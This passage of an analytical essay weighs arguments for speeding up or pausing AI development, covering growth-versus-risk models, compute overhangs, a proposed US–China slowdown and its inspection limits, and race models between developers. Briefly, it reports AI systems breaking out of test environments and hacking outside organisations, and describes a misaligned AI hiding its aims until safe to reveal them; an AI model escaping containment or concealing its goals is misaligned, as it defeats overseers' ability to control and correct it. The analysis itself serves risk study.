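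The assumption that policy is optimal is hard to accept. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of his scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight. He told Stanford GSB (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". If a rich country spends so little on a danger to its own citizens, greater wealth alone may not lead it to spend enough.

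Fear of rivals is one likely reason. A commenter in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argued that states will build dangerous weapons to avoid being conquered, however much their people consume. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that an earlier version of the model tied the worst risks to consumption, when he thinks technology drives them. The newer model makes risk depend on technology, which answers much of his objection but doesn't address rivalry. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who built the model, accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result.

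### When each advance carries its own risk

Some dangers come from making a discovery, whatever happens afterwards. A laboratory may create a virus that escapes the same day, or a company may train an AI that it cannot control. To model these dangers, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the yearly risk depend on the speed of progress, raised to a power ζ. When ζ is 1, speed does not affect the total risk, so ten risky experiments are as dangerous in one year as they are spread over ten. When ζ is above 1, experiments are more dangerous together than in sequence, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from one before starting the next. Faster progress then raises the total risk, unless policy responds. When ζ is below 1, faster progress lowers the total risk.

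Faster progress lowers the total risk in more cases when policy responds well. Once society is giving up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). This is partly because, in the model, one safety effort protects against every experiment under way. That assumption fits monitoring wastewater for new viruses, which costs about the same however many laboratories are at work, but not protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy. It also doesn't fit AI testing if each new system needs its own tests. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the effect of speed on transition risk ambiguous, and if transition risk were the only kind, stopping progress altogether would be safest.

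In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". This claim concerns technology as a whole and is compatible with slowing one especially dangerous part of it. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a post for business readers, takes the claim much further, advising executives that risk is "outrun" and never eliminated by waiting. Yet the post also quotes a passage in which Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow that faster growth can increase transition risk.

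Gan applies the same distinction to AI alone. Models already in use can do harm in any month, and each step to a stronger model adds a further risk however long the step takes. Slowing down without doing anything else therefore raises the total risk, because it adds months of exposure to existing models without making any step safer. Safety research done in the extra time can lower the risk. In Gan's scenario, which relies on the AI Futures Project's judgments, going from fully automated coding to AI that dominates top experts takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. A developer can cut that risk to 8% by first putting all its computing power into safety research, then following the original path up to a year late while continuing the research. Safety research that is only about as productive as the plan requires is enough to achieve this. If the research is less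 productive, the developer must exceed its limit on either danger or delay.

### How much risk economic growth can justify

Growth for its own sake could also be worth some risk of extinction. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone each year it runs. He values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, or six times a year's consumption. The AI is worth running until a year of life is worth g/δ years of consumption, where g is the growth rate and δ here is the AI's yearly extinction risk. With these numbers, that happens when people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption.

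How long people take to reach the limit depends on γ. When γ is 1, they should run the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold and carries a total extinction risk of about one in three. When γ is 2, they reach the limit after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen 57% and the total risk is 4%. When γ is 3, they should accept a total risk of only 2%. If the AI's yearly risk is instead 2%, the limit falls to 5, which is below the present value of life, so they should shut the AI down at once in all three cases.

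Jones considers a single gamble that brings infinite consumption immediately. With γ at 2, the gamble is worth at most a 7% risk of extinction, because more consumption hardly helps people who already have nearly everything they want. So γ above 1, the condition that lets growth make the world safer in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, also makes growth a poor reason to risk extinction.

If AI also improved medicine enough to halve the death rate, so that people lived 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk with 10% growth and γ at 2 would rise from 5% to 29%. Caring more about the future can raise the acceptable risk, because later generations would live longer too. In one of Jones's examples, with little discounting, it rises above 90%. That figure depends on treating a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the death of a tenth of the population. Jones notes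 that many people see extinction as worse, as Bostrom did in 2003.

His calculations also leave out the option of waiting for AI to become safer. Houlden (2024) added this option in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*. In August 2025, after finding an error in the original code, Houlden reported that a pause was the best choice under some of the settings tested.

### Whether AI would remove the other dangers

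Under Binder's rule, a successful launch ends all other extinction risks. McAleese defends this assumption by saying that an aligned superintelligence would not itself be a danger and would be powerful enough to eliminate the other risks. Bostrom makes the milder claim that it could help people avoid wars and counter new biological weapons. Critch and Krueger (2020) write in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* that safe AI could "in principle" automate many measures against other catastrophes.

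An aligned system could give its makers or users the power to prevent a war, but they may intend to win it instead. This problem hardly matters for natural hazards, since everybody wants to deflect an asteroid, but the risk from those hazards is tiny. The larger risks come from people in conflict, some of whom would use AI to attack.

A small change to Binder's rule shows how much depends on this. Suppose that a yearly extinction risk d₁ remains after a successful launch, and that the aim is to survive to some distant date. The condition for the best launch time becomes

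−p′(T) / (1 − p(T)) = d − d₁

Only the reduction in yearly risk counts as a reason to hurry. If superintelligence halved a yearly background risk of 0.1%, the best time to wait before launching it would grow from 29 years to 36. If it created as much new risk as it removed, people concerned only with survival would have no reason to launch it while safety work was still making progress.

AI may also increase the danger well before it can provide much protection. In slides from August 2025, Jones describes someone using a chatbot to design an extremely lethal virus that causes no symptoms for three weeks. He thinks people have been able to manage nuclear weapons because so few exist, and AI could give far more people comparable power. Critch and Krueger write that AI could conceivably cause human extinction without reaching human level.

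The argument for getting through a dangerous period quickly works if protection is sure to come at the end and hurrying doesn't make the final step riskier. Otherwise, it matters whether people wait before or after AGI. Suppose the yearly extinction risk is 0.1% now but would be 1% once AGI was widely available. Ten years of safety work would then carry about a 1% risk of extinction if done before AGI and nearly 10% if done after it. Bostrom's advice to hurry to AGI and pause there could still be right for a pause of a year or so, if safety research goes much faster once AGI exists, but it looks much worse for a pause of a decade.

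McAleese worries that if superintelligence comes late, humanity may have to face advanced synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology without its help. But AI that speeds up science would bring those technologies forward too. Hastening AI therefore improves the order in which technologies arrive only if defences come before the weapons they protect against.

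## Whether delay makes the later change more abrupt

In the models of the last two sections, waiting lowers the transition risk, whether quickly or slowly. A common argument against pausing AI is that waiting could raise this risk. Chips and algorithms keep improving while developers hold back from training stronger systems. When the pause ends, developers can use all those improvements at once, and AI may pass through the most dangerous levels of capability in months instead of years. Safety researchers would then have less time during the period when it would be most useful.

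This unused potential is called a compute overhang. In *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023), Zach Stein-Perlman measures it by how much leading developers could quickly improve their systems, especially by training with more computing power, if they wanted to and were allowed to. A developer that could train with 100 times its current computing power has an overhang of two orders of magnitude.

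### Starting early in order to go slowly

Sam Altman made this argument for OpenAI in a February 2023 essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote that many people at the company thought short timelines and a slow takeoff were the safest combination. If AGI came soon, developers would find it easier to coordinate, and takeoff would be slower because of "less of a compute overhang". A slow takeoff would give people time to solve the safety problem by experiment.

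Hadshar and Lintz (2023) set out the reasoning in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, though they did not work at OpenAI or fully accept its view. A slow takeoff is safer because researchers can use each generation of AI to help align the next, and because governments have time to react. Takeoff is also more likely to be slow if it starts early, while few companies are at the frontier and little computing power lies unused. A month during takeoff is more useful than a month before it, since researchers can then experiment on very powerful systems. They concede that a late takeoff would be safer still if it were just as slow, so the case for speed depends on delay making takeoff faster.

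A commenter on their post objected that companies can shorten timelines but can't choose the speed of takeoff, which depends mostly on the technology. The commenter then defended acceleration by imagining two equally likely worlds. In one, takeoff is fast whatever anyone does, and acceleration cuts the chance of survival from 1% to zero. In the other, overhangs matter, and acceleration raises that chance from 5% to 50%. Acceleration is much the better policy on these numbers, but only because of the 50% estimate. If acceleration raised survival in the second world to only 6%, the two policies would be equally good.

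The point about coordination is weaker now than in 2023, when Hadshar and Lintz could describe the frontier developers as a handful of Western companies, most of which took the risks seriously. The AI Futures Project now thinks a slowdown would need a deal with China.

Speeding up also uses up progress that would have come later. One guess from the 2023 debate was that advancing AI by a year now brings the end of the path only half a year closer, because investment, chip development and training new researchers all take time. Hastening then loses a year now and regains half a year near the end, which breaks even if the later time is twice as valuable. A commenter on Hadshar and Lintz reached the same ratio by assuming that chips and algorithms matter equally and that only chips improve during a pause, so a six-month pause would lose three months later.

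The researcher who made the half-year guess thought that further acceleration was probably harmful by then, though less harmful than it looked. A preliminary check of a small data set on AI and other technologies also found no sign that a large advance slows the progress after it. The case for speeding up now to gain time later is weaker still if the forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 are right, because the valuable late period has then already begun and there is hardly any later time left to gain.

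### How large a jump a three-year pause could allow

Suppose developers stop enlarging their biggest training runs for three years and then face no limit. The table uses round, invented growth rates for the three things that determine how capable the next model can be.

| Input | Normal growth per year | Three years, nothing else slows | Three years, the pause also slows the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
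| Computing power per dollar | 2× | 8× | 3.4× |
| Money for the largest training run | 2× | 8× | 1× |
| Results per unit of computing power | 3× | 27× | 3.4× |
| All together | 12× | 1,728× | 11× |

Multiplying the first two rows gives fourfold annual growth in training compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a similar rate for the most notable models, 4.1-fold a year since 2010. The last column assumes that chips and algorithms improve by 50% each year instead of doubling or tripling, and that budgets stay flat. The jump is then slightly less than one normal year's growth.

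One estimate from an online discussion put the jump after a three-year pause at 32,000-fold. It assumed that three new generations of graphics cards would come out in those three years, each quadrupling performance, for a 64-fold improvement in chips. Nvidia releases a new generation about every two years, and correcting for that alone reduces the estimate to about 4,000-fold.

The effect of a pause on safety depends on how long it delays AGI and how much it shortens the final stretch of development. Suppose AGI is four years away and a three-year pause starts in a year. If developers catch up completely within six months of the pause ending, AGI arrives less than half a year late, and they make the last three years of progress in those months. If the pause also slowed the inputs, as in the last column, AGI arrives about two years late. If developers don't catch up at all, AGI arrives three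 years late, and the final stretch is as long as it would have been without the pause.

A developer would find it hard to catch up completely in six months. At two recent giant sites, xAI's Colossus and OpenAI's Stargate centre in Abilene, the buildings, power supply and cooling took about nine months to build, and installing the chips took another two or three. A developer could scale up faster only if the data centres already existed for another purpose, such as serving customers with older models.

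Stein-Perlman adds that developers learn from each training run. A run of 10²⁸ operations would go better for a company that had done one of 10²⁷ a year before. AI progress also leads to further progress, since better models bring in revenue, attract researchers and help write the code for their successors, and a pause interrupts this. He thinks progress after a pause would fall somewhere between catching up fully and merely resuming at the old rate, but he does not know where.

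The risk of a sudden jump also depends on how the pause ends. A cap on training creates no dangerous jump as long as it stays in force and nobody can evade it, however large the overhang. The danger comes if the cap expires on a fixed date, is struck down in court or is dropped after a scare about a foreign rival. Stein-Perlman therefore suggests a cap that rises gradually, or one that is later replaced by safety tests of each large training run.

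### Looking for overhangs in other technologies

If pauses usually led to jumps, history should contain examples. For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress, taken from a database of 135 cost and production records and from 21 case studies. He looked for a steady trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. The pause had to have a cause outside the technology, such as a war or a law, and better inputs had to drive the recovery. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

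Heninger's answer was no. The closest case was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress on it in 1939, while engineers went on improving engines and developed the jet. Private buyers could not easily get jet engines until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very fast for two years, then stalled again without quite returning to the old trend. Heninger notes that few people spent much money on the record. In a more important field, somebody might have fitted a jet engine sooner, and progress would have been smoother.

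Fibre-optic cables followed the expected curve almost perfectly, but for a different reason. The pause came before a new generation of cables that needed three technical changes at once, while most earlier generations had needed one. Prohibition in the United States lasted from 1920 to 1933, during which industry in general became much more efficient. Heninger found no usable figures for the cost of making alcohol before and after Prohibition, but Americans drank less after it than before, which does not suggest a sudden fall in price.

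Even enthusiasts for nuclear power don't expect an overhang. Reactors were getting steadily cheaper in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Advocates say looser rules could make them ten times cheaper to build, whereas extending the 1960s trend to the present would imply a millionfold reduction in cost.

Some readers disagreed. One argued that nuclear power does have an overhang, because engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that utilities have barely used. But even this reader did not expect a full recovery, because the workforce and factories that would have grown up in the meantime do not exist. In the LessWrong discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, another reader pointed to warships, which the great powers limited by treaty between the world wars and then built very quickly. Heninger found tonnage figures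 that seemed to show an overhang for the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for any other great power's. A naval historian then persuaded him not to trust the figures, which mixed warships with supply ships and were at some points wrong by a factor of ten.

The search is weaker evidence than it would seem from the several hundred graphs it covered, because very few technologies have had a pause that was imposed from outside, ended completely and let the main input keep improving. The land speed record had such a pause, and it then rose unusually fast. AI may also depend more on one input than most technologies do. A reader of Heninger's post suggested that progress elsewhere is usually limited by research into the technology itself, whereas AI progress may be limited by computing power, which gets cheaper with or without a pause.

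An overhang can occur without a ban. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) notes that the World Wide Web spread quickly in the 1990s because offices and homes already had computers, many of them with modems. A new AI method that made much better use of existing chips could spread in the same way.

### Whether chip makers would slow down too

Heninger gives three reasons why a pause might not lead to a jump. First, governments seldom lift a ban completely. For example, American biologists stopped all recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 and resumed a year later under strict guidelines. Second, a ban deters investors, who move their money quickly, and researchers, who return slowly. Third, AI companies are among the largest buyers of advanced chips, so if they bought fewer, chip makers would earn less and have less reason to develop better ones.

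The last reason depends on what a pause covers. If governments limited only the largest training runs, companies would still need chips to run the models they had already built. By 2026 Second Thoughts was describing a compute crunch, so customers would probably use much of the capacity freed from training. A pause that also restricted chip factories would leave little overhang. Advanced chip factories are few and depend on a fragile supply chain, which could make them easier to restrict than research.

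The same facts weaken the argument of companies that cite the overhang as a reason to move quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that computing clusters now have more than 100,000 AI chips, cost billions of dollars and use as much power as a medium-sized city. A year after his essay, Altman was seeking money to expand chip production, and critics quickly pointed out that this would add to the overhang he had warned about.

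A company that keeps its chips in constant use leaves no hardware idle, but it can still build up an overhang, because what chips can do also depends on the algorithms they run. A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* thinks current language models learn new skills too slowly to cause an intelligence explosion, but that revenue from them pays for a vast stock of chips that some later method could exploit. On this view, every additional data centre makes a later breakthrough more abrupt, whether or not anyone ever pauses. Wanting to avoid an overhang is therefore a reason to use existing chips fully, but not to build more.

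### How long an agreed slowdown could last

A slowdown that ends before researchers have solved the safety problem may achieve little beyond creating an overhang. *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a joint American and Chinese slowdown, therefore aims to finish within about a decade. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) explains that the plan's designers reject a complete shutdown partly because they think it would be unstable. They expect an agreement to last longer if AI keeps improving and people share in the benefits.

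They give the deal about an even chance of dissolving or becoming much weaker by 2040. If it starts in 2030 and the risk is constant, that risk is 6.7% a year, and the deal would have a 71% chance of lasting five years and a 25% chance of lasting twenty. The risk might fall as inspectors gained experience, or rise as computing power accumulated and cheating became more tempting.

Laws within a country last longer than this. Heninger cites Zach Freitas-Groff's study of policies that American states narrowly adopted or rejected in referendums. The chance that a policy was still in force fell to about 40% over a few decades and stayed there, even after a century. The groups that win a ban usually still exist when it comes up for renewal, while the industry that opposed them has become poorer. But a treaty between rivals lasts only while both governments want it. Russia suspended its last nuclear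 arms treaty with the United States over the war in Ukraine, three years before it expired.

Another limit is hidden chips, which the designers estimate at about 1.5% of a country's stock. In the version of their scenario where China cheats, its secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. Because of that gap, they expect such a project to be slow and give it only about a 10% chance of secretly reaching AI that outclasses top experts by 2040.

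Half a million hidden chips is a plausible number. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be roughly a third of China's computing power. Smuggling chips past export controls is easier than hiding them from inspectors with access to factory records, and Epoch AI could find traces of many of the smuggled chips in indictments and news reports. Still, the range is wide enough that inspectors could miss several hundred thousand chips by starting from the wrong total.

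More efficient training could eventually make inspection completely ineffective. Training a leading model on scattered machines would be very hard today. The largest successful attempt reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, and the plan's designers estimate that training one frontier model this way would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. But if algorithms became three times more efficient every year, as in the worked example, the computing power needed for a given result would fall a thousandfold in a little over six years. A scattered training run the size of today's largest could then match today's frontier models.

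Small projects may gain less than that, because many improvements work best at large scale. Researchers at MIT found that replacing an older neural network design with the transformer, which today's language models use, made training about 6 times more efficient in small runs and 26 times more efficient in runs 30 times larger. This is why Plan A's designers want progress during the slowdown to come mainly from more chips, which inspectors can count, rather than from algorithms, which a rival can copy.

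### An overhang inside the slowdown itself

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) that that choice creates an overhang of its own. The plan holds back software progress when AI is close to an intelligence explosion. In the scenario, that explosion would otherwise lead to superintelligence in 2030, the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Lawfare. Meanwhile, the world keeps building data centres, which Davidson compares to filling a city with dry wood after stopping a fire at its gates.

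He calculates from the plan's figures that the stock of computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The designers estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year could then take two weeks in 2033 (25 times faster) or less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times faster).

The figure for 2040 is probably too extreme. A commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* pointed out that some steps take the same time however many chips there are, such as waiting a week to learn how an experiment went. If such waiting made up a tenth of the original year, an explosion in 2040 would take about five weeks, and one in 2033 about seven. If it made up only a hundredth, the 2040 explosion would take four days. Even seven weeks is far too short for governments to negotiate a new agreement during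 the explosion.

More chips would also let more companies and countries attempt an intelligence explosion, and each would have a reason to go first if it suspected the others. The plan also requires developers to publish their algorithms and has the governments decide which ones are too dangerous to use, so a country that broke the deal could immediately use all the forbidden ones.

How much a faster intelligence explosion matters depends on what would have happened without the slowdown. Davidson notes that if an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, making it faster does little additional harm. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented one, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, a failed slowdown could leave people much worse off than no slowdown.

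The deal's designers were aware of this problem. Kokotajlo said in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a race after the deal collapsed might use ten or a hundred times more computing power than a race without any deal. The designers propose to make the growth in computing power reversible. Each country would put its new data centres where the other can destroy them. If one side cheats, both lose what they have built since the deal began, but can fall back on older chips held in storage.

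Davidson doubts that governments would destroy each other's data centres if one side cheated. If the United States cheats, China can destroy the American data centres, but then it loses its own, and the Americans may already have copied their new AI elsewhere. China might prefer to keep its computers and race. To prevent quick rebuilding, both countries would also have to destroy their chip factories and most of their robots, which by then make up much of the economy. A president who hesitates for a few days may be too late. A government could also be tempted to destroy a rival's computers for other reasons. The post *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* describes a scenario in which China cripples everyone's data centres because its own economy depends on them less.

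Even if it worked, destroying data centres would be only a partial answer, because it would remove the extra chips but not the published algorithms. A new race would start from better software than the old one, so it would move faster even if the earlier balance of computing power were restored.

Davidson would rather begin by limiting chips and letting software improve slowly. He admits that this has drawbacks, because larger models that reason in readable language are probably easier to oversee than smaller ones that reason in a form people can't read, and because software leaks to secret projects. His main argument is that this choice is easier to change later, since countries can build more chips if they need to but will be very reluctant to destroy chips they already have. This is a good reason to limit chip production early in a slowdown, but not a reason to skip the slowdown, and Davidson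 is broadly sympathetic to Plan A.

### Whether safety work only postpones a worse failure

A more general argument applies the same worry to safety measures themselves. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argue that such measures can do more harm than good, in the way that better equipment might let a climber who is bound to fall do so from a greater height. They make three assumptions:

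1. AI systems will eventually fail, whatever people do.
2. The more powerful a system is when it fails, the more harm it can be expected to do.
3. Safety measures let systems become more powerful before they fail.

It follows that safety measures increase the expected harm. This is an argument for early failure rather than early success, so it is not quite an argument for hastening. But on this view too, delay makes the eventual event worse.

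The conclusion also depends on what happens after an early failure. A climber who falls from a low ledge stops climbing, whereas AI developers may carry on. Suppose that, without safety measures, a weak system fails and kills 1,000 people. With probability q, the shock persuades the world to stop building stronger systems for good. Otherwise a stronger system later kills everyone. With safety measures, the early disaster never happens, and a stronger system later kills everyone with probability r. The 1,000 deaths are tiny beside eight billion, so the safety measures save lives on average if

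r < 1 − q

If an early disaster had a 30% chance of stopping development, safety measures would be worth having as long as they reduced the chance of the final disaster to below 70%. Cappelen and his co-authors in effect set that chance, r, at 100%, so any chance that an early disaster would stop development counts against safety work.

There is little reason to set r that high. As in the models of economic growth, failure is not inevitable if the yearly risk keeps falling fast enough. Small failures also show little sign of stopping development. Lawfare recounts that in July 2026, AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI broke out of their test environments and hacked outside organisations, and both companies continued to develop stronger systems. A disaster with many deaths might have a larger effect, but the only way to find out would be to let one happen.

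People may also learn too little from early failures for the argument to hold. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that a misaligned AI which understood its situation might hide its aims until it no longer had to. Weak systems would then show the failures that strong systems had learned not to show, and leaving weak systems unprotected would not make the dangerous kind appear sooner.

The third assumption holds for only some safety measures. Training that makes a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell, and the sales pay for a more powerful successor. But a limit on training runs keeps systems weaker for as long as it lasts, and monitoring can reduce the harm from a system's failures without making the system more powerful. The argument is therefore most persuasive against safety work that developers treat as permission to build the next model, and weak against measures that slow them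 down.

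## Whether the most careful developer should try to be first

Someone who rejects every argument so far for speeding up AI in general may still want one careful developer to hurry. The argument goes:

1. Somebody will soon build dangerous AI, whatever any one developer does.
2. A careful developer, or a careful country, would handle it better than its rivals.
3. Being ahead would give it time to spend on safety, or influence over what others do.
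4. Its speed would not bring its rivals forward so much that this benefit disappears.
5. So it should move fast.

### What a lead is for

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best-known example, and it has given several reasons for building them. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says a major reason the company exists is that "it's necessary to do safety research on 'frontier' AI systems", meaning the most capable ones of the day. It argues that the worst problems may appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. *The Checklist*, a planning essay written from inside the company, likewise says that the company's safety work "depends in large part on our access to frontier technology".

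Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts more weight on influence. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a successful and careful company shows its competitors that they can be careful too. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He denies that a "Race to the Top" means rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

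The case for an American lead over China is mainly that it would keep authoritarian states from controlling AI and give democracies time to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls building too fast reckless, but he fears that not building would leave AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers". His second essay adds that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Amodei's warning that if democracies slow by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them.

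Of these reasons, only the wish for spare time requires a lead. A safety researcher whose best model is three months behind the leader's can still study most of the same problems. Amodei says a company has more influence when it is in first place but still has some when it is not. Much of Anthropic's case for building frontier models is therefore a case for keeping up.

### How competition affects caution

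A developer that starts out careful may cut corners once a rival is close behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of how careful the other teams were.

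Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind which team succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams with an enmity of 1, and each knows how capable the other is. Team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.2. B would drop every precaution to win, which would give it a score of 1.2. A can therefore afford a safety level of only about 0.3, because any more would let B pass it. A wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. The general rule is

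s = Δ / e

where Δ is the leader's advantage in capability and s cannot go above 1. Doubling A's lead to 0.6 would cut the risk to 40%. Halving the enmity would do the same, because B would then rather see A succeed than take a very large risk to beat it.

The table gives the average risk of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2.

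| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge raises the risk because it lets teams work out when cutting corners would be worthwhile. A team that knows nothing has to weigh a small gain in its chance of winning against a definite loss of safety, and with only two teams here the gain is too small. But a leader that sees a rival just behind it has a strong reason to cut corners. More teams usually raise the risk too. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than corner-cutting. With capabilities of up to 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because the winner is then more likely to be a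 strong team that feels no need to cut corners.

The rule that a longer lead allows more safety supports the careful-leader argument. But the leader's character hardly matters in the model. Even if A did not mind who won, it would keep its caution at 0.3, because any more would let a rival that takes no precautions win. The size of A's lead and how much B hates losing limit how cautious A can be.

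Racing looks worse in a variation on the two-team case where A commits to complete safety whatever B does. B can then win with a safety level just under 0.7 and has no reason to go lower, so the risk of disaster is about 30%, compared with 70% in the race. Even if B's precautions worked only half as well as A's, avoiding disaster would be slightly more likely than in the race (35% against 30%). Someone who cares more about safety than about winning should therefore refuse to race when the lead is small. At enmity 1 and with equally good precautions, racing becomes the better choice once the lead is above 0.5.

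The model cannot show whether a careful team should speed up, because chance decides how capable each team is. It also leaves out time, so nobody can learn by waiting, and it assumes that precautions always slow a team by the same amount. Armstrong and colleagues mention several possible refinements, including letting enmity vary between teams and making teams uncertain about their rivals. Their practical suggestions mostly concern the race itself. They would like teams to merge, agree on common aims and choose technical approaches in which skipping precautions gains little.

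Their result about information is a problem for the many current safety proposals that require openness. In November 2026, OpenAI published internal measurements of how well its models predict text. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. In the race model, publishing such figures can only do harm or make no difference if enmity is at its highest. Outside the model, however, rivals can hardly agree on a limit without a common measure of progress, and Armstrong and colleagues admit that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

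### The price of a longer lead

Suppose a careful developer expects to reach AGI in 30 months and its closest rival in 33. The careful developer raises more money and hires faster, which shortens its timeline by four months. Its rival responds and shortens its own by three. They now expect to reach AGI in 26 and 30 months, so the lead has grown from three months to four.

Everyone else has three to four months less before the first launch. If the careful developer always waits until its rival is about to catch up, the first launch comes after 30 months instead of 33. If it never waits, the launch comes after 26 months instead of 30.

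If the developer waits, researchers gain a fourth month to work on AGI itself but lose four months of work on weaker systems. That could be a good exchange. If safety progress surges just after AGI arrives, as Bostrom assumes, the fourth month would remove about 16 times as large a share of the risk as an ordinary month before AGI, or eight times if ordinary progress is 10% a year instead of 5%. But if a month after AGI were worth only two ordinary months, the developer would be giving up four months of progress to gain the equivalent of two. The exchange is also worse for governments than for researchers, because an extra month for one company to test its AGI does little for officials who needed those four months to negotiate a treaty.

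The outcome depends heavily on how strongly rivals respond. If they gained only one month, the lead would double to six months and the world would lose as little as one month. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but doesn't estimate by how much. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's racing leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he doesn't think the safety benefit justifies the added racing, especially since a company can set an example from second place.

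Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but held it back because it worried that a release would speed up its rivals. It used the model for safety research and began to deploy Claude only when the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 anyway. The episode supports the first premise, since one company's restraint did not stop the boom in chatbots. It also shows that a company can study a frontier model without releasing it, at least while it has other funding.

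Rivals can also advance by copying. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish Chinese capabilities that come from China's own chips, talent and data from those that come from the United States. The American sources include distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and training environments bought from American suppliers. Whenever the leading American model improves, followers have a better model to copy, so part of the leader's gain goes to its rivals even if they do not try any harder.

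### How large the leads are in late 2026

The leading American companies are almost level. On a widely used index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is first at its most expensive setting. At the next setting down, the leaders all score 62, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and that the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

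Most estimates of how far China is behind use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because China's best models are often open-weight. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days between a closed model first reaching a score and an open one matching it. On 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's open model, Ergo, was 177. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models have lagged by an average of four months since January.

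Other estimates of the gap are longer. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports a July study by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found a gap of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. In May, an American government centre had put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind and said the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the centre may have a political agenda and notes that an independent index showed a roughly constant gap.

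Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models are four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private results are probably the better guide to ability. The choice of unit matters too. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the performance gap had shrunk to a record low of about 3%. A few weeks later, Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, which is 28% lower.

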